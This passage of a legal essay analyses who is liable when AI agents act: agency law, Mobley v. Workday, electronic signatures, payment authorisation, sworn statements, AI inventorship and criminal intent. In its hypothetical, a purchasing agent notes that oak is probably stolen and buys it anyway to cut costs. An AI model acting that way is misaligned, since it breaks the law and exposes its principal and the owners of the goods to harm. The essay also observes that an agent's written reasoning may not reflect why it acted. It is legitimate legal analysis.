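Chang (2026) points out in *Algorithm as Agent* that the Restatement's comments treat the right to control as control, whether or not the principal uses it. A company that could review its AI agent's actions but never does therefore still has control. But a company can give up the right itself, as the sponsor did in *Batzel*, or rent an AI agent on terms that leave every setting to the provider. The federal appeals court in Denver also requires a much more intrusive right of control over an employee than over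 other agents.

Some of the companies that otherwise escape liability would be liable under negligence law. The Restatement makes a principal liable for carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy or supervise AI agents. Under such a rule, removing the approval step could itself be careless. But the Restatement's rule covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that this limit suits software whose behaviour is hard to predict.

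A more basic objection rests on the purpose of agency law, which Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law* describes as letting principals act through others while holding them to the consequences of their choices. A court that took this view would have good reason to reject any reading of the control rule that rewarded neglect.

Kolt would set control aside and ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. Courts would look at who had the results of safety tests and who could change the AI agent's design or operation. This removes the reward for dropping the approval step, because the company could have kept it. Kolt's test gives less guidance on dividing the cost when the developer could have trained a safer model and the deployer could have restricted what the AI agent controlled.

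### One AI agent, several masters

Several parties usually control an AI agent. Besides the companies that train and adapt the model, *Agents Aren't Agents* points to the host that sets its standing instructions and the user who supplies the task. The developer's safety rules override the user's wishes when the two conflict, so the AI agent cannot give the user the undivided loyalty that agency law requires.

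Some of this disloyalty is desirable. An AI agent that obeyed only its user would help that user commit crimes, which is why the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues warn against "AI henchmen". Commercial conflicts are harder to defend. Agency law lets one agent serve several principals, but an agent who acts for both sides of a deal must disclose this to both and treat them fairly. If the furniture maker's purchasing agent and the sawmill's sales agent run on the same developer's model, the two companies might not know. Kolt raises this possibility but leaves open what the developer should do.

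The law professor Christina Lee calls developers of AI agents "shadow principals". According to The Regulatory Review's summary of her argument, developers have a lasting but hidden influence over the agents and fit none of agency law's existing categories, so courts have no clear basis for imposing duties on them that would protect users and outsiders. Lee would rework duties such as loyalty to account for this influence.

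*Agents Aren't Agents* considers several ways to assign the traditional roles. A passenger who books through an airline's AI agent is only a third party dealing with the airline. An author who signs up with an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches books to publishers, looks more like a principal. The software cannot be LitAI's subagent, because a subagent must be able to answer to the author for its conduct and put the author's interests ahead of LitAI's. That leaves the possibility that LitAI itself is the legal agent, fully responsible for what its software does. As a company, LitAI can owe duties and pay damages. A federal court in California has let a lawsuit based on a similar idea proceed.

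### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. Every company rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. He relied on federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability, which define "employer" to include an employer's agent. He argued that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday, making it their agent and directly liable. He did not have to show that the software was a legal agent, because his theory treated Workday itself as the agent.

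Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024 but let Mobley revise it. In July 2024, she dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and the argument that Workday was an employment agency. According to the law firm Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), nothing supported the claim that Workday recruited candidates. Lin allowed the claims of disparate impact, which concern practices that disadvantage a protected group regardless of intent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday was the employers' agent, because its software was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. She found nothing in the discrimination statutes that distinguished delegating a task to software from delegating it to a human.

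The case grew in May 2025, when Judge Lin let the age claim proceed on behalf of a nationwide group of applicants, after Workday disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025 she included applicants whom employers had screened with tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday later argued that rejected applicants could not bring disparate-impact claims under the age law, because an earlier ruling in their favour had deferred to a government agency's interpretation, and the Supreme Court had since ended such deference. Judge Lin disagreed, and in March 2026 Workday asked for permission to appeal before trial.

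In June 2026, she again refused to dismiss most of the claims (Global Payroll Association, 2026). She let Mobley pursue the theory that the software penalises signs of disability such as gaps in employment, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary. By late July the court had ordered Workday to hand over a list of every company using its AI hiring tools (Flanagan, 2026, *Mobley v. Workday Is a Warning About Opaque AI, Not AI Itself*), but it had still not ruled on the facts. The rulings so far establish that the agent theory is legally possible. Writing in September, Chang expected the case to reach summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, within the next few years.

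In this case greater autonomy increases the vendor's exposure, the reverse of the incentive that worries Oliver and Kolt. Judge Lin contrasted Workday's product with a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort workers by date of birth and remove everyone over forty. The spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because the employer made the decision. Chang extends this into a test of how much weight the vendor's output carries. A vendor is an agent if it screens out applicants before any human sees them, or if recruiters almost never override its recommendations. The publisher of an open model that an employer downloads and runs itself is not an agent, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

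Control is the difficult element to establish because employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules. Chang answers that employers can still end the contract, change the settings, audit the results and overrule individual decisions. But customers can do most of these things with almost any business software, so this kind of control cannot by itself distinguish agents from toolmakers. The distinction has to depend on how much weight the vendor's decision carries.

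California has adopted a similar rule. Its employment regulations of October 2025 define an employer's agent as anyone who performs a function the employer traditionally performed, including through an automated decision system. A purchasing agent that chooses suppliers also does work that employees used to do. But Mobley relies on statutes that make an employer's agent directly liable, and neither the hinge supplier nor the injured driver could cite such a statute if they sued the company behind the furniture maker's software.

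## Signatures, authorisations and sworn statements

Two programs can form a contract without any human noticing, but some contracts are enforceable only if signed. In most American states, a court will not enforce a contract to sell goods for $500 or more against a party that has not signed a written record of it. If the furniture maker wants to get out of its two-year timber deal, its lawyers could concede that a contract exists but argue that it is unenforceable because nobody signed it.

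### Who signs when software clicks "I agree"

UETA defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that is attached to or logically associated with a record, and that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record". The federal E-SIGN Act has almost the same definition.

A human buyer who clicks "I agree" on a website intends the click to secure the goods and create an obligation to pay for them. In its official comments, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws treats this intent to do something legally significant as the hallmark of a signature, so someone who uses a digital key only to open a file has not signed anything. Courts have ruled both ways on printed fax letterheads, depending on whether the sender meant the letterhead to authenticate the message.

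Suppose the furniture maker's agent reaches the last page of the sawmill's order site, ticks the box and places the manager's stored signature at the foot of the contract. The mark exists and is attached to the right record. The agent is not a person, so someone else must have executed or adopted the mark, most obviously the furniture maker, which stored the signature and let the agent use it. Intent is harder to establish, because nobody at the company meant to sign this contract or knew that it existed when the agent clicked.

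A court could look for the intent to sign before the moment of signing. In one of UETA's official examples, a company programs its computer to order goods when stock figures fall within set parameters, and the computer sends a purchase order bearing the company's name. Both the order and the signature are attributable to the company. But the furniture maker set no such parameters. The manager's intent resembles that of a company giving a clerk a rubber stamp, except that the clerk looks at each document and means to stamp it.

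A court could also look later. A manager who discovers the contract and lets the deliveries continue has arguably adopted the signature.

Courts will probably find a signature in most such cases, since UETA is meant to keep ordinary deals from failing merely because they are electronic, and the company gave the software access to its signature. The result should be different if the agent found a scanned signature in an old email and used it unprompted, because nobody would have adopted the mark for any purpose.

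Proving whose act a signature was is a separate step. Section 9 of UETA allows proof "in any manner", including access codes, cryptographic keys and evidence that a security procedure worked. UETA creates no presumption in favour of a signature that passed such a procedure, so a stronger procedure only makes the evidence more persuasive. This evidence can defeat a claim that a hacker placed the order, but if the agent and the manager use the same login, it cannot show which of them clicked. This hardly matters for a timber order, since either click binds the company, but it matters a great deal when the law requires a particular human to sign.

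### Automatic names in England, personal signatures in the EU

English judges have considered whether a name that a computer adds automatically counts as a signature. In *J Pereira Fernandes v Mehta* (2006), a company director offered by email to guarantee a debt personally. English law enforces such a guarantee only if it is in writing and signed. The email did not end with his name, but the email system had put his address at the top. The court held that the address was not a signature because nothing suggested that he meant it to authenticate the offer.

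*Neocleous v Rees* (2019) reached the opposite result. Two solicitors settled a dispute over land beside Windermere by email, and a contract to sell land also needs a signature. One solicitor's email program added his name and contact details to every message. The judge held that this footer was a signature because someone had deliberately set it up, the solicitor knew it would appear, and he had typed "Many thanks" just above it. The recipient could not have known whether he had typed the name or the program had added it.

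*Neocleous* helps the sawmill because the court accepted an intention formed when someone chose a setting, and gave weight to how the message looked from outside. But the solicitor in that case wrote and sent the email himself, and only his name was added automatically, whereas an AI agent also writes the text. If the manager had set up a sign-off for the agent's emails, the case would be fairly close to *Neocleous*. If the model added the manager's name because business letters usually end with one, the case would be closer to *Mehta*, even though the sawmill would receive the same email.

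Under the EU's 2014 eIDAS regulation, only a natural person can be a signatory. A company instead uses an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it. A qualified signature, the highest grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. It requires a signing key that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, keep under their sole control. A manager who lets an AI agent use that key at will may not meet this condition. A seal suits an AI agent better because it doesn't imply that a human approved the contents, but it cannot replace a human's signature where national law requires one.

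### Was the payment authorised?

Payment law has its own test of consent, which in the United States depends on who is paying and how. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* gives an example in which a consumer tells an AI agent to buy a replacement filter and the agent buys the wrong one at double the price.

If the money came from a bank account, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 applies. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) describes how the Act divides losses between the consumer and the bank. A consumer's loss from an unauthorised transfer is capped at $50 if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at $500 if they report it within 60 days. The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorised, and the consumer bears the whole loss if it was.

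Regulation E of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the Act. Its *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines a transfer as unauthorised if a person other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card or code, so a consumer who lends a debit card to a relative is fully liable if the relative overspends, until the consumer tells the bank that the relative may no longer use it.

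On one reading, an AI agent is in the same position as the relative. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin, calls it largely settled that a user who gives credentials to a third party, "human or AI", is generally responsible for what follows.

The other reading relies on the regulation's definition of "person" as a natural person or an organisation. Software is neither, so the exception for borrowed cards would not apply. The bank would have to prove actual authority, and a consumer who asked for one filter did not authorise the purchase of another. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unsettled whether connecting an AI agent to an account triggers the exception.

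The word *person* is also a problem for the second reading, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the consumer initiates it. If the AI agent is not a person, either the consumer made the transfer with a tool, or the company that runs the agent made it with a card the consumer had supplied. The consumer's claim fails in both cases. The consumer has a stronger argument when a criminal hijacks the agent, because Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who initiated it got the card or code from the consumer by fraud.

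Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) notes that banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers, which might give consumers another way to recover their money. But a bank that paid the exact sum the agent requested to the shop the agent named can reply that the transfer was correct and that only the agent's purchasing decision was wrong.

Credit cards fall under a different regulation, which treats a charge as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. This test is worse for the consumer, but Goodwin points out that cardholders can also dispute charges for goods they did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed. The shop usually bears that loss. Companies have the least protection. If the furniture maker and its bank have agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure, and the bank follows it in good faith, a payment order generally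 binds the furniture maker even if nobody authorised it.

Regulators have not resolved the question. Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), by a company that handles payment disputes for merchants, found no Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule or guidance on AI agents as of November. It also reports that Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that this was not the time for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame. In Britain, the Treasury consulted on whether its rules on payment consent need to change, closing the consultation in October.

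Private companies have been quicker. According to Chargeflow, Visa's rules of October 2026 make the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", the company whose agent does the buying. The provider must first obtain the cardholder's consent and verify their identity, and must keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. PYMNTS's *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the bank told customers in November that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money. But the Electronic Fund Transfer Act does not let consumers sign away their rights under it, so if a court adopted the second reading, a bank's terms could not override that reading.

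Much will depend on records. A bank may be able to see what an AI agent spent but not what the shopper allowed. Bankers discussed this problem at a November conference covered in PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Google's payment protocol addresses it with cryptographically signed "mandates", one recording the shopper's instructions and another the contents of the cart. These would show that the filter cost more than the shopper's limit, but they would not resolve Goodwin's example, in which an agent books a flight that meets every stated condition and leaves the passenger one hour between flights to clear customs and recheck bags. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November, largely avoids the problem for now by having the user approve each payment with a face scan or similar check.

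### Statements that someone must stand behind

Signing an order commits a company to pay, but signing a sworn statement affirms that the signer believes it is true. A company does not form that belief by letting software use its login. UETA reflects this difference in section 11, which allows electronic oaths and notarised documents but requires the electronic signature to be that of the person authorised to perform the act.

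In US federal proceedings, a witness can usually replace an oath with a signed declaration "under penalty of perjury". A person commits perjury by wilfully declaring something material that they do not believe to be true. Suppose the furniture maker sues the sawmill, and the furniture maker's AI agent drafts a declaration about late deliveries and adds the manager's stored signature. If the manager never knew about the declaration, the manager has not lied, and no person has made the declaration before the court. If the manager let the agent file such declarations unread, the manager had no belief about the deliveries. That arguably meets the "does not believe" requirement, but proving wilfulness would be difficult. California's penal code addresses this directly by treating an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement of something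 the speaker knows to be false.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports. Each must state that they have reviewed the report and that, to their knowledge, it contains no material falsehood. Securities regulators do not let anyone else sign for an officer, even with a power of attorney. An officer who has an AI agent read the report instead of reading it themselves might truthfully say they know of no falsehood, but the statement "I have reviewed this report" would still be untrue. A knowingly false certification can bring up to ten years in prison, and a wilful one up to twenty.

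Taxpayers also sign their returns under penalty of perjury, and blaming the software has generally not protected them from penalties. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the Tax Court upheld a penalty against a man who blamed his tax program, reasoning that the software is only as good as the information its user enters. This reasoning fits an AI agent less well, since the agent may collect the figures itself from bank records and emails. But the taxpayer still has to sign, and can hardly claim reasonable care over a return they never read.

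A rule can avoid the problem of belief by requiring the signer to check, as Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure does for court filings. A lawyer, or a party without one, must sign every filing. Whoever presents it to the court certifies that its claims have support, to the best of their knowledge "formed after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". A lawyer who did not check cannot use an honest belief as a defence.

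In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal judge in Wyoming applied this rule to a filing that cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. One lawyer had found them with his firm's AI tool. In February 2025 the judge fined him $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues $1,000 each for signing the filing without reading or checking it, although neither had used the AI tool or meant to mislead anyone. They would have been in the same position if an AI agent had applied their signatures with their permission.

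### Inventors and authors

Patent law also requires a sworn statement in which inventors declare that they believe themselves to be the original inventor. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied for US patents on two inventions that he said an AI system called DABUS had made on its own, and he submitted the declaration on the system's behalf.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US federal appeals court for patents ruled against Stephen Thaler, who had named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor on patent applications. The Patent Act calls an inventor an "individual", which ordinarily means a human being, and requires the declaration to state what the inventor believes of "himself or herself". The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023, and Britain's Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler that December. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a compromise in 2024, allowing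 an application that named Thaler as the inventor and added that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention.

Thaler also tried to register copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, listing his "Creativity Machine" as the author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington held that an author must be human. The Copyright Act never defines "author", so the court looked at what its other provisions assume about authors. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, can pass to a surviving spouse and children, and requires a signature to transfer. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case too, in March 2026.

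Neither ruling prevents people from using AI. The copyright court did not decide how much a human must contribute, because Thaler had told the Copyright Office that he contributed nothing and could not change his account on appeal. In November 2025, the US Patent Office replaced its 2024 guidance on AI-assisted inventions. Under the new guidance, AI is a tool, like laboratory equipment, and the test is whether a human conceived the invention.

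These rules are easy to apply when an applicant discloses, as Thaler did, that an AI system devised the invention. An applicant can instead name themselves as the inventor. The declaration would be false, and knowingly making it is a crime, but the Patent Office presumes that the named inventor is the real one and rarely has reason to ask.

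## Crimes that require a guilty mind

An applicant who falsely claims to be an inventor commits a crime only if they know the claim is false. Most serious crimes likewise require an act and a matching state of mind from the same legal person.

An AI agent can buy stolen goods without any person having the guilty mind that the crime of receiving them requires. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person commits this crime by acquiring or keeping someone else's property while knowing it is stolen or believing it probably is. Suppose the furniture maker's purchasing agent finds a seller offering oak at a third of the usual price, with no paperwork. The agent writes in its working notes that the oak is probably stolen, then buys it because its task is to cut costs. A yard worker unloads the lorry and suspects nothing. The company now has stolen oak, but nobody who works there believes it is stolen.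 To convict anyone, a prosecutor has to connect the purchase to a person with a guilty mind.

### Using software to commit a crime

People sometimes commit crimes through others who are not to blame. If an adult sends a five-year-old to deliver illegal drugs, the adult is guilty and the child is not. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy would apply this rule, called innocent agency, to people who commit crimes through AI systems. Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, think courts could do this but might not need to, because they could treat AI software as a tool. Someone who hits a person with a rock has committed the battery, and a court could treat AI software the same way, as a more complicated tool. Under a US federal statute, anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a federal crime if they did it themselves is also as guilty as if they had done it.

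A manager who knows that a seller deals in stolen timber, and tells the agent to buy from that seller, is therefore guilty on any of these theories. But each theory requires the manager to intend the crime, or at least to know that it will happen, and an instruction to spend less on timber shows neither. A manager who privately hopes that the agent will find stolen oak has a guilty purpose, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove it from such an ordinary instruction.

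Hallevy's second model is for software that does something its user did not plan. He named it after the natural and probable consequences rule, under which an accomplice to a theft is also guilty of a murder the thief commits along the way, if the murder was reasonably foreseeable. Abbott and Sarch call the name odd because Hallevy also applies the model to people who were merely careless and never planned a crime. The rule is controversial even for human accomplices, and the UK Supreme Court abandoned a similar one for England in 2016.

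In one of Abbott and Sarch's examples, hackers use an AI system to drain a fund, and the system also shuts down an electrical grid. The hackers are guilty of the theft. If they should have foreseen the blackout, a prosecutor could charge them with an offence of recklessness or negligence. If nobody could have foreseen it, the closest precedent is felony murder, which can make a burglar guilty of murder when a startled homeowner has a fatal heart attack. Felony murder covers only deaths, so Abbott and Sarch suggest a new offence for other harm caused by criminal uses of AI. None of this applies to the furniture maker's manager, who planned no crime.

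### Aiding and abetting

Someone who helps another person commit a crime can be guilty of that crime. If an AI agent acted alone, there is no other person's crime to help with. The rule is more useful for charging a company that supplied an AI system to a human criminal. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers, prosecutors generally have to prove that the company took an active step to further the crime and wanted it to succeed.

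Just Security compares two American prosecutions to show how much evidence it takes to prove a guilty mind. The classified-advertising website Backpage edited prostitution adverts to remove explicit language and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others. The delivery company FedEx shipped drugs for illegal online pharmacies, allegedly after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as its other customers. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, without explaining why. The judge had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for such pharmacies.

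A developer that sells a general-purpose AI agent looks much more like FedEx than Backpage, though it would look more like Backpage if it adjusted the agent to help customers buy stolen goods. The US Justice Department has also signalled restraint. In an August 2025 speech about digital assets, Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of its criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime."

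Florida is testing how far this rule can go. On 21 April 2026, its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University the year before that killed two people and wounded six (Schneider, 2026, *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*). Prosecutors had read conversations between ChatGPT and the alleged gunman. Uthmeier said, "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder." His office cited a state law that makes anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as responsible as the person who carries it out (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*).

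The legal problem here is the same as with an AI agent, although ChatGPT was only answering questions. ChatGPT is not a person, so OpenAI itself would have to be the accomplice. Uthmeier accepts this, and FOX 13 Seattle's *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that there is nothing new about holding corporations liable for crimes. His office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to hurt themselves or others, and its policies on reporting crimes to the police. It also asked for organisational charts and a list of the staff who work on ChatGPT.

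These records could show what OpenAI's employees knew about dangerous users and who decided how to respond. They are unlikely to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted a shooting to happen, which aiding and abetting normally requires. Manslaughter might be easier to argue, because in Florida it can be based on culpable negligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that OpenAI caused the deaths, even though someone else decided to shoot.

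Uthmeier also sued OpenAI on 1 June, and in September he proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring (Law360, *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*). Florida would have little need for such a law if its existing one clearly covered OpenAI. At the end of September, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer 2026) reported a further step in the lawsuit and still described the criminal inquiry as one into possible charges.

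### Recklessness and negligence

If a crime requires only recklessness, prosecutors do not have to prove that anyone wanted or expected the harm. Even so, they have rarely succeeded against the makers of dangerous technology. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and three passengers died. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and left it in place to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

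In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber and instead charged the backup driver, who had been streaming a television show and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. *Operational Agency* uses the case to illustrate how blame can fall on the nearest human, however little control that person had. The charge was not arbitrary, because the driver's job was to watch the road, but it did not address the decision to rely on one bored person as the safeguard.

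A case about dogs may be the better precedent for AI agents, since a dog also acts without instructions and cannot be guilty of anything. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. The dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs about 30 times before. Professionals had told Knoller to muzzle and train them, and she admitted she was not strong enough to hold them. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court held that she could be convicted of murder if she was aware that her conduct endangered someone's life.

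Just Security concludes that an AI developer would have to behave about as badly as Knoller did. It would have to receive repeated, credible warnings of a specific, serious harm and then refuse to adopt workable safeguards. General knowledge that AI agents sometimes misbehave would not be enough. This seems right for a developer with millions of customers, but a company that has seen its own agent do the same dangerous thing several times is much closer to Knoller's position.

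Recklessness is also not enough for many of the crimes an AI agent might commit in business. It is enough for manslaughter, but receiving stolen goods requires knowing or believing that the goods are stolen. A manager who realises that the purchasing agent might buy stolen oak, and leaves it running, is reckless but not guilty of that crime. Negligence is enough for even fewer serious offences, mainly those involving a death.

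Abbott and Sarch argue instead that the gap in the law lies in harm that nobody could have foreseen. They start with a case from 2015, when Swiss police seized a program called Random Darknet Shopper along with its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. As part of an art project, the program had received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and a gallery displayed whatever arrived. The authorities returned everything except the Ecstasy, and a prosecutor accepted that possessing the drug had been a reasonable way to provoke public debate.

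People who let a program shop at random on the dark web can expect it to buy something illegal, so that case does not show a gap. Abbott and Sarch therefore imagine a version in which Harvard uses an AI system to buy class materials for new students. The system learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material, and students die. The programmers and the university have lawful aims and take reasonable care, so nobody intends the purchase, ignores a known risk or misses an obvious one.

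Abbott and Sarch call cases like this Hard AI Crimes. Legislators could make it a crime to build any system that might foreseeably cause some kind of serious harm, but Abbott and Sarch reject this because every technology carries some risk. They write that most of the internet's early developers would probably be guilty under such a law.

The stolen oak example suggests that the gap is wider than Abbott and Sarch think. They see no gap where harm is foreseeable, because the law could punish recklessness or negligence. But if a crime requires knowledge, legislators would first have to change its definition. Until they do, a company can foresee that its agent will sometimes buy stolen goods, yet nobody at the company is guilty when it does.

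### A company without a guilty employee

US federal law makes a company guilty of crimes its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. In the New York Central case of 1909, an assistant traffic manager paid illegal rebates to favoured shippers, and the railroad was found guilty along with him. This applies even to very junior employees, so if a trainee buyer at the furniture maker had bought the oak believing it was stolen, the company could be guilty of receiving it. When an AI agent replaces the trainee, there is no employee whose guilt can be attributed to the company.

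In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved pooling employees' knowledge, but this helps prosecutors only a little. If an accounts clerk saw how cheap the oak was and the yard worker noticed another firm's stamp on the planks, a prosecutor could argue that the company knew both facts. But only the AI agent concluded that the oak was stolen, and its notes are not an employee's knowledge.

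Just Security expects that courts will increasingly hold companies criminally liable for what their AI agents do, as they do with employees. Courts would ask whether the act fell within the agent's "employment" and whether its purpose was to benefit the company. The oak purchase easily meets both conditions. However, the 1909 rule makes a company liable for a crime its employee committed, and an AI agent does not commit one. Just Security's main example of courts moving in this direction, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, was a civil case about carelessness, which did not require a guilty mind.

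The *Model Penal Code* requires more than federal law does to convict a company. For most serious crimes, the board or a senior manager must have authorised, committed or "recklessly tolerated" the offence. Leaving a misbehaving AI agent switched on may be reckless, but it meets this test only if what the agent does is an offence. A purchase made by software is not an offence when there is no guilty person behind it.

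English law traditionally treated only the acts and intentions of a company's most senior people as the company's own. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop charged the full price for washing powder that Tesco had advertised at a discount, because the shop's manager had failed to check the shelves. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a shop manager was not part of Tesco's "directing mind and will". Tesco could therefore blame him as it would an outsider, and it escaped conviction. This approach, called the identification rule, made large companies very hard to convict, since their directors rarely handle such details.

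The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxed the rule for economic crimes such as fraud and false accounting. A company is now guilty if a senior manager commits one of these crimes while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone who plays a significant role in running all or a substantial part of the business. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extends this approach to all crimes.

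Replacing a trainee buyer with an AI agent therefore changes less in England than in the United States, because a trainee's guilt would not have counted as the company's under either English rule. The replacement would matter in England if software took over a senior manager's decisions. The Act requires a senior manager to be an individual, so an AI system would not qualify even if it ran all of the furniture maker's purchasing.

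### Whose intent do an agent's notes prove?

Many AI agents write out their reasoning as they work, which gives prosecutors a record that seldom exists for human suspects. The purchasing agent's notes record the belief that the crime of receiving stolen property requires. American hearsay rules probably would not keep the notes out of court, because those rules cover statements by people. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the notes were genuine.

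The notes are good evidence of what information the agent had, but weaker evidence of why it bought the oak, since the reasoning a model writes down does not always match the process that led to its action. Unlike with a human, investigators can check the reason by running the agent again with one fact changed, such as adding proof that the seller owns the oak, to see whether it acts differently.

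Computer scientists have tried to turn the legal definitions of intent into tests for software. They start from direct and oblique intent, which correspond roughly to purpose and knowledge in the *Model Penal Code*. Such a test would examine what result an AI agent was pursuing and what else it predicted would happen. The test works less well for systems that choose actions without predicting the results.

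Such a test could establish that the agent acted as a guilty human would have, but not that any person was guilty. The agent's notes are evidence of the manager's state of mind only if something connects them to the manager, most simply that the manager read them. If the manager reads them a week after the delivery and keeps the oak, he or she is guilty from then on, because the crime covers keeping stolen goods as well as acquiring them. A manager who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids reading the notes may be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge. The notes can also help the defence, for example by showing that the agent asked for proof of ownership and received a convincing forgery.

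*Operational Agency* would make much wider use of an AI system's records. It proposes treating the system's goals as evidence of human intent, its predictions as evidence of what people could foresee, and its safety features as evidence of how much care they took. A causal graph would then link the people, companies and AI systems involved and show what each contributed. In one example, a user asks an AI system for a report on market trends, and the system creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The graph would trace the copying back through those agents to the choices of the user, the deployer and the developer.

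Goals are strong evidence when they are specific. A developer that rewards a system for getting around copyright protection has shown its purpose, but a goal like "cut what we pay for timber" is no evidence that anyone meant to buy stolen goods. The argument about predictions has a more serious problem. *Operational Agency* compares a developer to a drug company that cannot call a side effect unforeseeable when its own clinical data predicted it. But people at a drug company collect and study those data, whereas an AI agent can produce thousands of pages of notes that nobody opens. Unread notes show what a company could have found out, which may prove negligence but not that anyone knew the oak was stolen.

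### Convicting the software

Under Hallevy's third model, courts would convict the AI system itself, so they would not need to find a guilty human. He argues that if a system meets every requirement of an offence, nothing should prevent its conviction, and he compares AI systems to companies, which courts already convict. The comparison fails on the most important point, because a company's guilty mind comes from the people who work there. The legal scholar Ying Hu answers that a robot's rules for making moral decisions can play the same role as a company's internal decision-making structure. Her argument covers only robots that make significant moral decisions, can explain them to humans and act without immediate supervision.

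Abbott and Sarch accept that there is a coherent case for punishing AI, since a conviction could help deter future harm and would publicly condemn what happened to the victims. They reject the idea because of its drawbacks. Courts would have to invent an equivalent of a guilty mind and hear expert testimony on whether the software gave enough weight to people's interests. The law would also have to make AI systems legal persons, which might encourage people to trust them too much and could lead to further rights for them, as it did for companies. Some software would also be hard to punish, such as a program running on a blockchain that nobody can switch off.

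Abbott and Sarch would rather hold a human or a company responsible than the AI itself. Each AI system would have a Responsible Person. For a commercial product, this would by default be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, then the user if no developer can be found. New laws would give the Responsible Person duties of supervision and care, and breaching those duties negligently or recklessly would be a crime. Abbott and Sarch have serious reservations about going further and punishing people who did nothing wrong, and they generally prefer civil liability to criminal law for harm caused by AI.

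This proposal has the advantage of punishing people for something they did themselves. For the stolen oak, however, the default Responsible Person is the company that sold the purchasing agent, even though the furniture maker chose what the agent could buy and kept the timber. Abbott and Sarch suggest letting the owner, developer and user of a non-commercial system agree on a different Responsible Person in advance, but the purchasing agent is a commercial product. They also thought in 2019 that Hard AI Crime was not yet a big enough problem to justify harsher rules, though they expected their judgement might change as AI systems did more.

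## Computer break-ins by AI agents

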